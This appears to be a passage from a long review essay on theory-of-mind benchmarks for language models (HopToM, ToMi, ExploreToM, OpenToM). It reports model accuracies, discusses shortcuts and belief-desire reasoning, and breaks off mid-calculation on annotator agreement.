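You et al. built HopToM so that every layer of a nested question would matter. They decided who would know what, and who would know about that knowledge, before writing the stories. Characters look away at the wrong moment, watch in secret, lie, make mistakes or learn later what someone else knew. Each of the 100 sets of events is written both as a story and as a dialogue. Each text has five "certified" questions, one at each level from first to fifth, all with full effective order. It also has four control questions with shared events or answers that match a simpler question's.

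Four models from 2026 answered the 1,000 certified questions directly, without answer options.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
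| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The average falls from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. It may rise slightly at fifth order because the deepest layer depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck.

Effective order explains only part of the decline. On the controls for the story versions, the four models scored between 32.5% and 55.5%, roughly 4 to 11 points above their averages on certified questions from second to fifth order. The comparison is inexact because the certified scores include the dialogues. If shared events and coinciding answers made questions easy for these models, the gap should be much larger. Long chains in complicated stories seem to be hard for them even when events are shared or answers coincide.

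Shortcuts made a much bigger difference for two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. The correct answer to some certified questions still matches the real location, the answer to a shorter chain, or the first or last character's own belief. At second order and above, Gemma got 64% of these questions right and Qwen got 56%. Each got only 10% of the rest right.

When these models got a fourth-order question wrong, their answer was often correct for a shorter version of the question (75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's). The researchers then blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the full chain of beliefs made its answer more than 100,000 times less probable. For these errors, hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter chain usually had the largest effect and hiding the one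 that settles the full chain had almost none, so the models had followed only part of the chain.

### People, prompts and answer options

The scores don't show that models are worse than people at nested-belief questions. In a study by You et al., 20 people read three of the stories and got 33.3% of the certified questions right overall and 6.7% at fourth order. They couldn't reread the stories, so some of their errors were probably failures of memory, and three stories are too few for a firm estimate. But participants in Wilson et al.'s study could reread theirs and, without extra help, still did barely better than guessing on questions with five layers.

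Direct answers also understate what the models can do. The table gives average accuracy for the same four models on certified questions. In HopTrace, a method developed by You and colleagues, a model records the story's events and a program works out the answer.

| Method | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Direct question, reasoning mode on | 60.5% | 57.9% |
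| HopTrace | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| HopTrace, reasoning mode on | 83.2% | 85.8% |

Turning on the models' reasoning mode tripled their accuracy on fourth-order questions, so the drop from 73.5% to 20.0% without it understates what they can do.

The answer format matters even more for Claude Opus 5.5, which went from 34.0% to 92.4% on the story versions when given seven options, counting certified and control questions together. GPT-6 Sol gained only 2.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 6.2. You et al. prefer open answers because options give hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers. That concern is fair, but the wrong options came from the same story and could include the real location or the answer to a shorter chain. Claude must have used a good deal of information about the characters to reject them so reliably, and its open answers did not show this.

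### Theory of mind or bookkeeping?

HopTrace divides the work between a model and a program. The model reads the story once and writes a list of records, each giving a location, who learned of it, whose own belief changed, and who knew that others had learned of it. The program searches the records backwards for the latest event that settles the full chain of beliefs and returns its location. The program does not model minds, but the combination averaged 76.6% on the certified story questions, compared with 55.2% for step-by-step prompting.

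Replacing the model's records with correct ones raised accuracy on a set of 90 questions from 73.1% to 100%. The perfect score is unsurprising because the program applies the same rules that determine the correct answers, but it usefully shows that all the remaining errors on these questions came from the records. You et al. also had the models apply the search rules themselves. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly, but GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the program's accuracy. These two could follow a chain of beliefs once they had written down who knew what.

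The search is bookkeeping, and good bookkeeping removes much of the difficulty of nesting. Wilson and colleagues calculated how many combinations of mental states a person would face if they tried to consider them all. With *A* people, *L* locations and *R* layers, the number is

*AL*(*AL* − *L*)^(*R* − 1)

Two people and two locations give 4 possibilities at one layer and 64 at five. The program goes through the records at most once per layer without listing these possibilities, so its work grows only linearly with the length of the chain.

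ExploreToM provides further evidence that keeping track of events is a large part of the difficulty. On the hardest sets of stories that its search program found, GPT-4o got 9% of first-order questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got none, so a benchmark can be very difficult with almost no nesting. Sclar and colleagues also separated questions that characters would answer differently from those they would all answer the same way. GPT-4o got 58% of the first kind right but only 37% of the second, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The gap may be partly due to the search, which selected stories that led the models to make mistakes, but the errors weren't confined to cases where beliefs differ.

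Training results, however, suggest that practice in following events is not enough by itself to do well on ToMi. Sclar and colleagues trained a small version of Llama on ExploreToM's stories, and its accuracy on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. In a separate comparison, they varied the share of training stories in which characters' beliefs differ and found that a high share was crucial for good ToMi performance.

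The records are harder to dismiss as bookkeeping, because to write them a model has to judge that someone on the phone missed what happened in front of them, or that a person watching in secret knows something without the others realising it. Inferring what people know from what they could perceive is part of theory of mind on any ordinary definition, and HopToM's stories demand more of it than ToMi's entrances and exits. But HopToM covers only definite beliefs about specified facts. It leaves out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs that characters infer from indirect clues, which would all be much harder to reduce to a list of who saw what.

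## Why do ToMi's characters have no preferences or motives, and what does that remove?

Predicting what someone will do usually requires knowing what they want as well as what they believe. ToMi's characters don't want anything, however many layers of belief a question has. In 2024, Xu and colleagues criticised false-belief tests, including the ones psychologists use with people, because the characters have no preferences or personality and nothing explains why Anne would want to move the object.

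### A move without a reason

ToMi's characters have no motives because Le and colleagues' program chooses the mover at random and keeps no record of anyone's goals. Carter might be hiding the potato, tidying up or getting ready to post it, and the story would read the same. Abigail has no reason for leaving the porch either.

The only preferences in ToMi are in sentences like "Oliver dislikes the kitchen". The program chooses a character, a thing and one of four verbs ("likes", "dislikes", "loves" or "hates") for each one. It does this after writing the main events, so a character's tastes can't affect what anyone does.

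Le and colleagues added these sentences as noise, so that a model could learn less from how often a story mentions a place or an object. Some of the sentences mention things that play no part in the story. Nobody in the story about Carter and Abigail goes near a kitchen, and in another published example Aiden dislikes the grapefruit, but the only food in the story is a potato. If all the random choices in the published procedure are equally likely, about one in nine of these sentences describes the tastes of a character who never appears in the events. The procedure also allows a story to state that Abigail loves the potato and then that she hates it.

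These sentences carry no information about any of the answers, so a model does best to ignore them. Using them could even lower its score. If Abigail hates the potato, a reader might reasonably expect her not to look for it at all, but the correct answer is still the container where she thinks it is. A network that trains on thousands of these stories is therefore rewarded for ignoring the only information about what the characters like.

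### Belief and desire together

People normally explain an action by a belief and a desire together, which is called belief-desire psychology. Sally looks in the basket because she wants her marble and believes it is there. In a study with Karen Bartsch, Wellman (1988) set this out as a scheme in which perception leads to beliefs, while emotions and bodily states such as hunger lead to desires. A belief and a desire produce an action, and the person reacts to its outcome. People are happy or unhappy depending on whether they got what they wanted, and surprised if the outcome isn't what they believed it would be.

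Predicting what someone will do requires knowing both what they believe and what they want. If Abigail has to open either the suitcase or the envelope, we can predict her choice only if we know where she thinks the potato is and whether she wants it or wants to avoid touching it.

| What Abigail believes | She wants the potato | She wants to avoid the potato |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the suitcase | opens the suitcase | opens the envelope |
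| It is in the envelope | opens the envelope | opens the suitcase |

The same false belief can lead to opposite actions, depending on what the character wants. ToMi only covers the case where the character wants to find the object, because the question "Where will Abigail look for the potato?" already implies that she does. She will therefore look where she believes it is, so the respondent only has to identify her belief, even though the question is worded as a prediction of behaviour. Second-order questions such as "Where does Carter think Abigail searches for it?" similarly imply that Carter expects her to want it.

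Wellman and Bartsch also kept the desire fixed in their tests of children, but they stated it. In one story Sam wants to find his puppy, which might be in the garage or under the porch, and he thinks it is not in the garage. The child has to say where Sam will look. In a follow-up Sam changes his mind about where the puppy is, so the child has to predict a different action from the same desire. Three-year-olds could make predictions like these. The stories were easier than a false-belief test because the children didn't know where the puppy really was, so their own knowledge couldn't interfere with their prediction.

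Children understand desires before they pass false-belief tests. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe evidence that three-year-olds, and to some degree two-year-olds, can use a person's desires to predict and explain her actions, and know that people are happy when they get what they want. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a five-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test also understands desires. Language models learn very differently, so a high score on false-belief tests does not justify the same assumption about them.

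### Working backwards from an action

People often see what someone does and have to work out why. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. His walk alone doesn't show why he went. He may want a book and wrongly believe the library is open. He may be almost certain it is closed but need the book so badly that he goes anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and have come to use the return box.

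The paper treats this as a problem of probability. For a belief *b*, a desire *d* and an observed action *a*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*b*, *d* | *a*) = *P*(*a* | *b*, *d*) · *P*(*b*, *d*) / *P*(*a*)

The left-hand side is the probability of a particular belief and desire, given the action. On the right, *P*(*a* | *b*, *d*) is how likely a person with that belief and desire would be to act this way, and *P*(*b*, *d*) is how likely that combination was before anyone saw the action. Dividing by *P*(*a*), the overall probability of the action, makes the results add up to 1.

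Suppose Anne has moved Sally's marble from the basket to the box, which also holds Sally's hat. Before Sally comes back, we think there is a 0.1 chance that she knows about the move and a 0.9 chance that she wants the marble rather than the hat. We assume that these are independent, that she knows where the hat is, and that she always goes to where she thinks the object she wants is. Sally then comes back and goes to the box.

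| Does Sally know about the move? | What she wants | Probability beforehand | Where she would go | Probability after she goes to the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | marble | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | box | 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47 |
| Yes | hat | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | box | 0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05 |
| No | marble | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | basket | 0 |
| No | hat | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | box | 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47 |

The three rows that lead to the box have a total probability of 0.19, so we divide each by 0.19. The chance that Sally wants the marble has fallen from 0.9 to 0.47, and the chance that she knows about the move has risen from 0.1 to 0.53 (0.10 / 0.19). Her belief and her desire are no longer independent. If we learn that she came for the marble, she must have known where it was. If we learn that she came for the hat, the chance that she knew about the marble goes back to 0.1.

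ToMi has no questions of this kind. It never shows a character searching, so there is no search to explain. Its wording would also remove the difficulty, because someone who is told that Sally is looking for the marble can ignore both rows with the hat.

Sally's expression could show whether she came for the hat or the marble. If she is surprised to see the marble in the box, she didn't know about the move, so she must have come for the hat. If she isn't surprised, she knew, and there is a 0.9 chance that she came for the marble. Wu, Baker and colleagues point out in *Joint inferences of belief and desire from facial expressions* that research on theory of mind has tended to neglect this evidence, although reactions can reveal mental states that actions leave ambiguous.

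### How people read beliefs and desires from a path

Baker and colleagues built a model that allows for beliefs and desires of different strengths. They tested it with animations of a hungry student walking around a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building may hide one of them. In one animation, the student sees the Korean truck but walks past it to look behind the building. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck never appears.

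The model reaches conclusions like this in three steps:

1. The student's belief is a probability *b*(*y*) for each possible arrangement *y* of the trucks. When he is at position *x* and sees *o*, the model updates it: *b*ₜ(*y*) ∝ *P*(*o*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *y*) · *b*ₜ₋₁(*y*). The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".
2. Each action costs him one point, and eating at a truck earns a reward that depends on how much he likes its food. He takes action *a* with probability *P*(*a* | *b*, *x*, *y*) ∝ exp(*β* · *Q*(*b*, *x*, *y*, *a*)). Here *Q* is the total he can expect if he takes that action, and *β* sets how reliably he chooses the best one.
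3. The model considers many combinations of starting beliefs and rewards. It works out how likely each one makes the path that the student took, and multiplies this by the probability of the combination beforehand.

An example with invented numbers shows why a path can leave the answer open. Say the Korean truck is five steps away and worth 40 points to the student, so going straight there earns him 35. The hidden spot is ten steps away, and from there it is 15 steps back to the Korean truck. He thinks there is a probability *p* that the Mexican truck, worth 80 points, is in the hidden spot, and he has no interest in the Lebanese one. If he goes to look, he can expect

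70*p* + 15(1 − *p*)

points, which is more than 35 if *p* is above 0.36. If Mexican food is worth only 60 points to him, *p* has to be above 0.57. A student who goes to look may therefore love Mexican food or be fairly confident that the truck is there.

Sixteen people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the hidden spot. The researchers correlated the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and two simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

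| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The model in the second row makes the same mistake as a three-year-old who always names the marble's real location. It still inferred desires moderately well, because people tend to walk towards what they want, but it was almost useless for inferring beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer from actions than desires are. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

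The experiment was small, and the researchers chose the model's settings to fit the ratings. They also left out the trials in which the animation stopped halfway, because many participants reported finding them confusing. The gap between the models is better evidence than the exact figures. It suggests that people consider beliefs and desires together and take account of what the student could see, though they need not calculate the way the model does. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version of the model that also infers what the person perceived.

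### Which mental states ToMi covers

Desire is one of several mental states that ToMi's questions don't cover. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compare benchmarks using the seven categories of ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), which Beaudoin and colleagues published in 2020. Chen and colleagues describe ToMi as covering only one of these categories, beliefs.

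| Category in ATOMS | What ToMi contains |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Four of the six questions about each story |
| Knowledge | The reader must work out who knows about the move, but no question concerns it directly |
| Percepts (what someone sees or hears) | The reader must work them out from entrances and exits |
| Desires | Random likes and dislikes, and the assumption that everyone is looking for the object |
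| Intentions | None; the mover has no stated purpose |
| Emotions | Nobody reacts to any event |
| Non-literal communication, such as irony | None; the characters never speak |

Le and colleagues describe theory of mind as the ability to reason about "intents and beliefs", but all six of their questions are about where something is or where someone will look for it, not why anyone acts. "Why did Carter move the potato?" would have no answer, because the story gives him no purpose. "Why did Abigail look in the suitcase?" could have an answer, but the story ends before she looks. It therefore also leaves out her reaction, such as surprise at finding the suitcase empty or annoyance with Carter for moving the potato.

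ToMi tests only part of what deception requires. To trick Abigail, Carter has to know that she will still think the potato is in the suitcase, and one of the second-order questions tests this. But he also has to want her to be wrong. A thief and someone tidying the porch could both know that Abigail missed the move, and ToMi's questions would have the same answers for both.

### Do tests for people lack motives too?

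Xu and colleagues' criticism is too broad if it is meant to cover every human test. In the original Maxi story, as PsyBlog retells it, Maxi's mother has bought chocolate to make a cake. Maxi sees her put it in a blue cupboard, then goes out to play. While he is out, she uses some for the cake and happens to put the rest back somewhere else. She moves the chocolate for an ordinary reason, and a child needs no explanation of why Maxi would want it. Wimmer and Perner were also interested in more than mistaken searches. The title of their paper, as given on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, refers to children's "understanding of deception".

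The standard question, which asks where Maxi will look, doesn't test whether a child understands the motives in the story. The mother's purpose makes the story more natural, but Maxi will look in the blue cupboard whether she was baking or cleaning. When Wellman and colleagues summarised the story for their meta-analysis, they left out the cake, and the mother just moves the chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer.

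Xu and colleagues are more accurate about the later tests. Wellman and colleagues recorded whether each version of the test presented the change as a trick on the character. Stories that did not present it as a trick usually gave no motive, and only rarely gave an innocent one, such as putting things away.

The meta-analysis found that a trick in the story makes the test easier, by about the same amount at every age. A trick multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.9, or by 2.1 after the researchers adjusted for age, whether the story stated or pictured the character's belief, and whether the object was still there at the end. Even with a trick and the most helpful version of the other two task features, children did better than chance only from about 40 months.

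Wellman and colleagues suggest that a trick may help because it draws attention to what the victim thinks. A trick is also a clue that the victim will be wrong. A child or a model could use that clue without understanding the motive any better, so adding a motive to a false-belief test can change how hard the belief question is.

### The case for stripped-down stories

One reason to leave motives out is that it makes a model's failures easier to interpret. If a model fails a story in which Carter is jealous of Abigail and hides her potato, it may have misunderstood the jealousy, the hiding or what Abigail saw. A failure on a ToMi story has fewer possible explanations. Le and colleagues chose artificial stories because they allow this kind of control and detailed analysis, which they considered especially useful in early research. They also liked the question-and-answer format because it separates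 theory of mind from game theory and other issues that arise in tests with several interacting agents.

Stories without preferences or motives are also easier to score. As long as the reader accepts ToMi's conventions about who sees what, each question has one right answer that a program can work out. A question about why Sally went to the box may only have a probable answer, which depends on how likely we already thought she was to want her hat. To score it, researchers would have to collect people's judgements, as Baker and colleagues did, or say enough about Sally to rule out the other explanations.

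Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argue on similar grounds for keeping the task as a test of one aspect of understanding minds, but not of theory of mind as a whole. Children under two already recognise other people's goals, join in pretend play and copy what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Bloom and German also compare typical three-year-olds with older autistic children who also fail the task. The task doesn't distinguish between the two groups, although the three-year-olds are far better at communicating, pretending and dealing with other people.

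These arguments justify keeping desire fixed while testing belief, but not leaving it out of every question. The story about Sam's puppy states both what he wants and what he thinks, and still has only one right answer. The same is true of Abigail and the two containers. A program could write each story twice, once with Abigail wanting the potato and once with her avoiding it, and ask which container she will open. A model that always chose the container where she believes the potato is would then get half the answers wrong.

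## What happened when OpenToM gave characters preferences and intentions?

Xu and colleagues built OpenToM to address their own criticism of ToMi. It gives characters likes and dislikes, and gives the mover a personality and a reason for moving the object. It also adds an attitude question, which asks how the observer would feel about what the mover did. In early 2024, the best model tested came close to people at judging whether a character knew that the object had moved, but was far behind them on attitude. The later models with published attitude scores are still behind, including one trained on OpenToM. Those scores don't cover the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

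### From a ToMi world to a motivated story

Each story starts from a ToMi world, with two characters, an object and some containers. Xu and colleagues turned it into a story in six steps:

1. A program decides whether each character likes or hates the object, and what each believes about the other's taste. It flips some of these beliefs at random, so a character can be wrong about what the other likes.
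2. The program gives the mover one of three personalities. A considerate mover acts for the observer's comfort, an inconsiderate mover for their own, and a negativistic mover tries to make the observer uncomfortable.
3. The personality and the preferences determine a rough aim. GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests three actions that would serve it, each with a new place for the object and a purpose. It then picks the most considerate, selfish, ostentatious or adversarial of the three, depending on the mover.
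4. The program assembles a plot in three paragraphs. The first gives the preferences, the second describes how the characters came across the object, and the third gives the mover's personality, intention and action.
5. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes the plot up in about 200 words. Its instructions are to leave out the observer's attitude and to stop right after the main event.
6. People check that the story makes sense and doesn't give away any answers. They revised 17.8% of the drafts because the wording hinted at an answer or overlapped too much with a question.

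The aims in the third step follow a simple scheme:

| Mover's personality | Relevant preference | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | thinks the observer likes the object | make it easier for the observer to get |
| Considerate | thinks the observer hates it | make it harder to get |
| Inconsiderate | likes it | make it easier to get for themselves |
| Inconsiderate | hates it | make it harder to get |
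| Negativistic | thinks the observer likes it | get rid of it |
| Negativistic | thinks the observer hates it | show it off |

In one published story, Diego hates scarves and Amir loves them. Both notice a scarf in a basket on the patio, and Diego, who is inconsiderate, moves it to a donation bin.

OpenToM has 696 stories with 23 questions each, for a total of 16,008 questions. Of these stories, 596 average 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 45 in ToMi. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other 100, which average 492 tokens.

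Xu and colleagues also removed ToMi's ambiguity about who saw what by stating in each story whether the observer saw the move. This makes the stories clearer, but the reader no longer has to work out what the observer missed.

### The rubber duck

The paper's main example is about Sam, the observer, and Amy, the mover. Sam loves a rubber duck in a basket. Amy is considerate but wrongly believes that Sam hates the duck, so she puts it in her own backpack to spare him the sight of it. Sam sees only that Amy has taken his favourite duck.

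The 23 questions about each story fall into three groups:

- **Location** (ten questions). The coarse version asks whether a character thinks the object is still in its initial place. The exact version asks where the character thinks it is.
- **Multi-hop** (twelve questions). These add a further step of reasoning to the location question. Some ask how full a container has become from a character's perspective, and others ask whether the object has become easier or harder for a character to get.
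- **Attitude** (one question). The answer is positive, neutral or negative.

Every question except the attitude question has a first-order and a second-order version. The answers below are for Sam's own point of view and depend on whether he saw the move.

| Question about Sam | Sam saw the move | Sam missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Does he think the duck is still in its initial place? | no | yes |
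| Where does he think it is? | Amy's backpack | the basket |
| How full does he think the backpack is now? | more full | equally full |
| How easy does he think the duck is to get? | less accessible | equally accessible |
| What is his attitude towards Amy's action? | negative | negative |

Answering the accessibility question takes some knowledge of social norms. The duck is harder for Sam to get because people don't normally take things out of someone else's backpack without asking. A rule is enough to answer the fullness question. A character who knows about the move thinks the new container is fuller and the old one emptier, and one who doesn't know thinks neither has changed.

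The attitude question is different because its answer doesn't depend on whether Sam saw the move. It is about how he would feel about the action, so the respondent has to assume he knows about it, even in stories where he misses it. The respondent also has to assume that Sam doesn't know Amy's reason. Tsvilodub and colleagues sorted OpenToM's questions by the ATOMS categories, listing beliefs and percepts for the location questions and adding desires and emotions for the attitude question.

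### Keeping Amy's reason out of Sam's view

Xu and colleagues set out what affects what in a causal diagram with two parts:

- The mover's preference and personality, and sometimes the observer's preference, lead to the mover's intention, which leads to the action.
- The action and the observer's own preference lead to the observer's attitude.

The observer can see only the action and knows only his own preference. The correct answer is therefore

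*att*\* = argmax *P*(*att* | do(*act*), *P*ₒ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observer's preference, *act* is the mover's action, and argmax picks the attitude with the highest probability. The expression do(*act*) treats the action as if it were set from outside, so that it carries no information about the mover's motive. For Sam, this means estimating how someone who loves the duck would feel about it being put in Amy's backpack.

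A model could take a shortcut around this by inferring Sam's attitude from either Amy's kind intention or her considerate personality. Both shortcuts would work well if movers always knew what observers liked, because considerate movers would then please them and negativistic movers would annoy them. The false beliefs from the first step make both shortcuts unreliable.

| Mover | Is right about the observer's taste | Is wrong about it |
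|---|---|---|
| Considerate | does what the observer would want | does the opposite |
| Negativistic | does the opposite of what the observer would want | does what the observer would want |

If these movers were wrong half the time, their personality would not help predict whether the action suited the observer. Amy's mistake puts her in the top right cell. An inconsiderate mover follows their own taste, so whether the result suits the observer depends partly on chance.

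### The first results

Xu and colleagues tested six models in December 2023 and January 2024. They scored them by macro-averaged F1 because some answers are more common than others. For each possible answer, precision is the share of the model's uses of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases with that correct answer that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

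The macro average is the mean of these scores over the possible answers. Suppose 35% of attitudes are negative and a model always answers "negative". Its precision is 0.35 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that answer is 0.52. It scores 0 for the other two answers, so its macro average is 0.17. Always giving the most common attitude scored 0.174 in the paper, which implies that no attitude is much more common than the others.

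GPT-4-Turbo performed best overall. The last column shows Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters after Xu and colleagues trained it further (fine-tuned it) on OpenToM.

| Question | People | GPT-4-Turbo, direct | GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | GPT-4-Turbo, SimToM | Llama 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first-order | 0.990 | 0.643 | 0.942 | 0.838 | 0.978 |
| Coarse location, second-order | 0.993 | 0.442 | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
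| Exact location, first-order | 0.990 | 0.507 | 0.450 | 0.485 | 0.600 |
| Exact location, second-order | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.187 | 0.217 | 0.495 |
| Multi-hop, first-order | 0.855 | 0.658 | 0.835 | 0.720 | 0.936 |
| Multi-hop, second-order | 0.770 | 0.637 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.784 |
| Attitude | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.580 | 0.488 | 0.547 |

Step-by-step reasoning brought GPT-4-Turbo close to human performance on first-order coarse location and on both kinds of multi-hop question, but it raised the attitude score by less than 0.04. SimToM, which first filters the story down to what one character knows, lowered the attitude score. That is surprising, since the attitude question is supposed to depend on what the observer doesn't know. But OpenToM's stories mix preferences, motives and events in ordinary prose, so they are harder to filter than ToMi's one-event sentences. The best attitude score was 0.617,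 when GPT-4-Turbo first wrote and answered its own follow-up questions.

The contrast is clearest after fine-tuning. Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a few hundred stories raised its score from 0.391 to 0.978 on first-order coarse location, which tests who knows about a move, but only from 0.375 to 0.547 on attitude, which tests how the observer would feel about it. Attitude improved less even though Xu and colleagues had repeated those questions to give them five times as many training examples as any other type.

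The models also did worse on questions about the observer than on questions about the mover. On first-order coarse location, GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers scored 0.464 higher for movers than for observers, and the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 0.711. Only the observer can have a false belief about the object's location, because the mover always knows where they put it. Averaging the scores for both characters therefore makes a model look better at false beliefs than it is.

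Longer stories made most location questions harder. GPT-4-Turbo's direct score on first-order coarse location fell from 0.643 to 0.522 on the 100 long stories. Its attitude score rose from 0.544 to 0.580, so story length doesn't seem to explain its difficulty with attitude questions.

### Reading Sam's feelings off Amy's personality

When GPT-4-Turbo answered the attitude questions directly, it recognised 95% of negative attitudes but only 26% of positive ones and 19% of neutral ones. The other prompts produced the same pattern. These figures don't quite fit the F1 score of 0.544. With three almost equally common answers, recalls this low would give a score below 0.5, so the figures may come from a different sample.

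To find out why, Xu and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer matched the mover's personality. A wrong "positive" matched if the mover was considerate, and a wrong "negative" matched if the mover was inconsiderate or negativistic. The table gives the share of GPT-4-Turbo's errors that matched.

| Correct answer and error | Direct | Step by step | SimToM | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
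| Neutral, answered "positive" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 94% |
| Neutral, answered "negative" | 80% | 76% | 76% | 82% |
| Positive, answered "negative" | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models wrongly link the observer's attitude to the mover's personality. In the rubber duck story, a model making this mistake would answer that Sam is pleased because Amy is considerate.

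The second row is much weaker evidence than the first. Two of the three personalities count as a match for a wrong "negative", so if all three were equally common, errors unrelated to personality would still match 67% of the time, only a little below the observed 76% to 82%. In the first row, only one personality counts as a match, so chance would give about 33%. The shares in the first and third rows are both well above chance.

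However, these shares can't separate the effect of personality from that of intention, because a considerate mover also has a kind intention and the story usually describes both. A model that judged Amy's action by her intention would make the same errors as one that judged it by her character, and both would be using information Sam doesn't have.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The best published attitude score comes from a model that Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM in 2026. They compared three ways of training the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5: on correct answers alone, by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and by reinforcement learning with written reasoning before each answer. Their scores are accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores above.

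| Question | Untrained | Answers only | Reinforcement, no reasoning | Reinforcement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first-order | 49% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Coarse location, second-order | 51% | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Exact location, first-order | 48% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Exact location, second-order | 33% | 68% | 71% | 85% |
| Multi-hop, first-order | 55% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
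| Multi-hop, second-order | 53% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Attitude | 36% | 65% | 36% | 76% |

Reinforcement learning without written reasoning almost doubled accuracy on first-order coarse location questions but left accuracy on attitude questions at 36%, close to guessing among three answers. With written reasoning, attitude accuracy rose to 76%, still 22 points below first-order coarse location and 11 points below the 87% rate at which two human annotators typically agreed on attitude questions.

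Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had learned the right cues. They made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". Over all question types, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% after training on answers alone, and from 89% to 81% after reinforcement learning with reasoning. If a model is right on a share *a* of the original questions and a share *b* of the altered ones, it must be right on both versions of at least *a* + *b* − 1. Dividing by *a* gives the smallest possible share of its original successes that survived the change:

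(0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 ≈ 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.59 for the model trained on answers alone. The model that writes out its reasoning therefore relies more on what the characters want, but up to a fifth of its successes may still depend on something else.

Training on other false-belief datasets does not seem to help with OpenToM. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model on seven combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and a set of conversations. On OpenToM's exact-location and multi-hop questions, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step. They left out the attitude questions, but there is little reason to expect gains there from training that didn't improve the belief questions.

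Models without special training have made little visible progress. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 149 of OpenToM's stories. Five of the models, including one called Jev, are decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability instead of writing text. The study groups one question per story under goals, desires and intentions. These must be the attitude questions, because OpenToM has only one attitude question per story and no other questions that fit. Coarse location and multi-hop questions are grouped under belief.

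| Model | Attitude | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | 48.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna got only five more attitude questions right than GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, and it did worse on the belief questions. But this is a poor test of what recent models can do, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with its reasoning mode off and Luna ran at low effort. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, written reasoning was what helped most with attitude questions.

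Small open models are no better. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters averaged 36% to 43% on a mix of attitude questions and first-order multi-hop questions. Giving them a few solved questions from related stories raised the average to 56% for Llama 3.1 and 60% for Qwen2.5, but lowered it from 36% to 29% for OpenAI's GPT-oss.

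Every model with published scores on both attitude and simple location questions therefore still has a gap between the two. The leading reasoning models may not, since they are far more capable than any model in these tables, but none of these studies tested them on the attitude questions.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The human score of 0.862 measures how well three annotators agreed with one another on a sample of 100 stories. It isn't a score against the answer key, and it isn't a ceiling. Suppose each annotator gives the consensus answer with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two annotators then agree with probability

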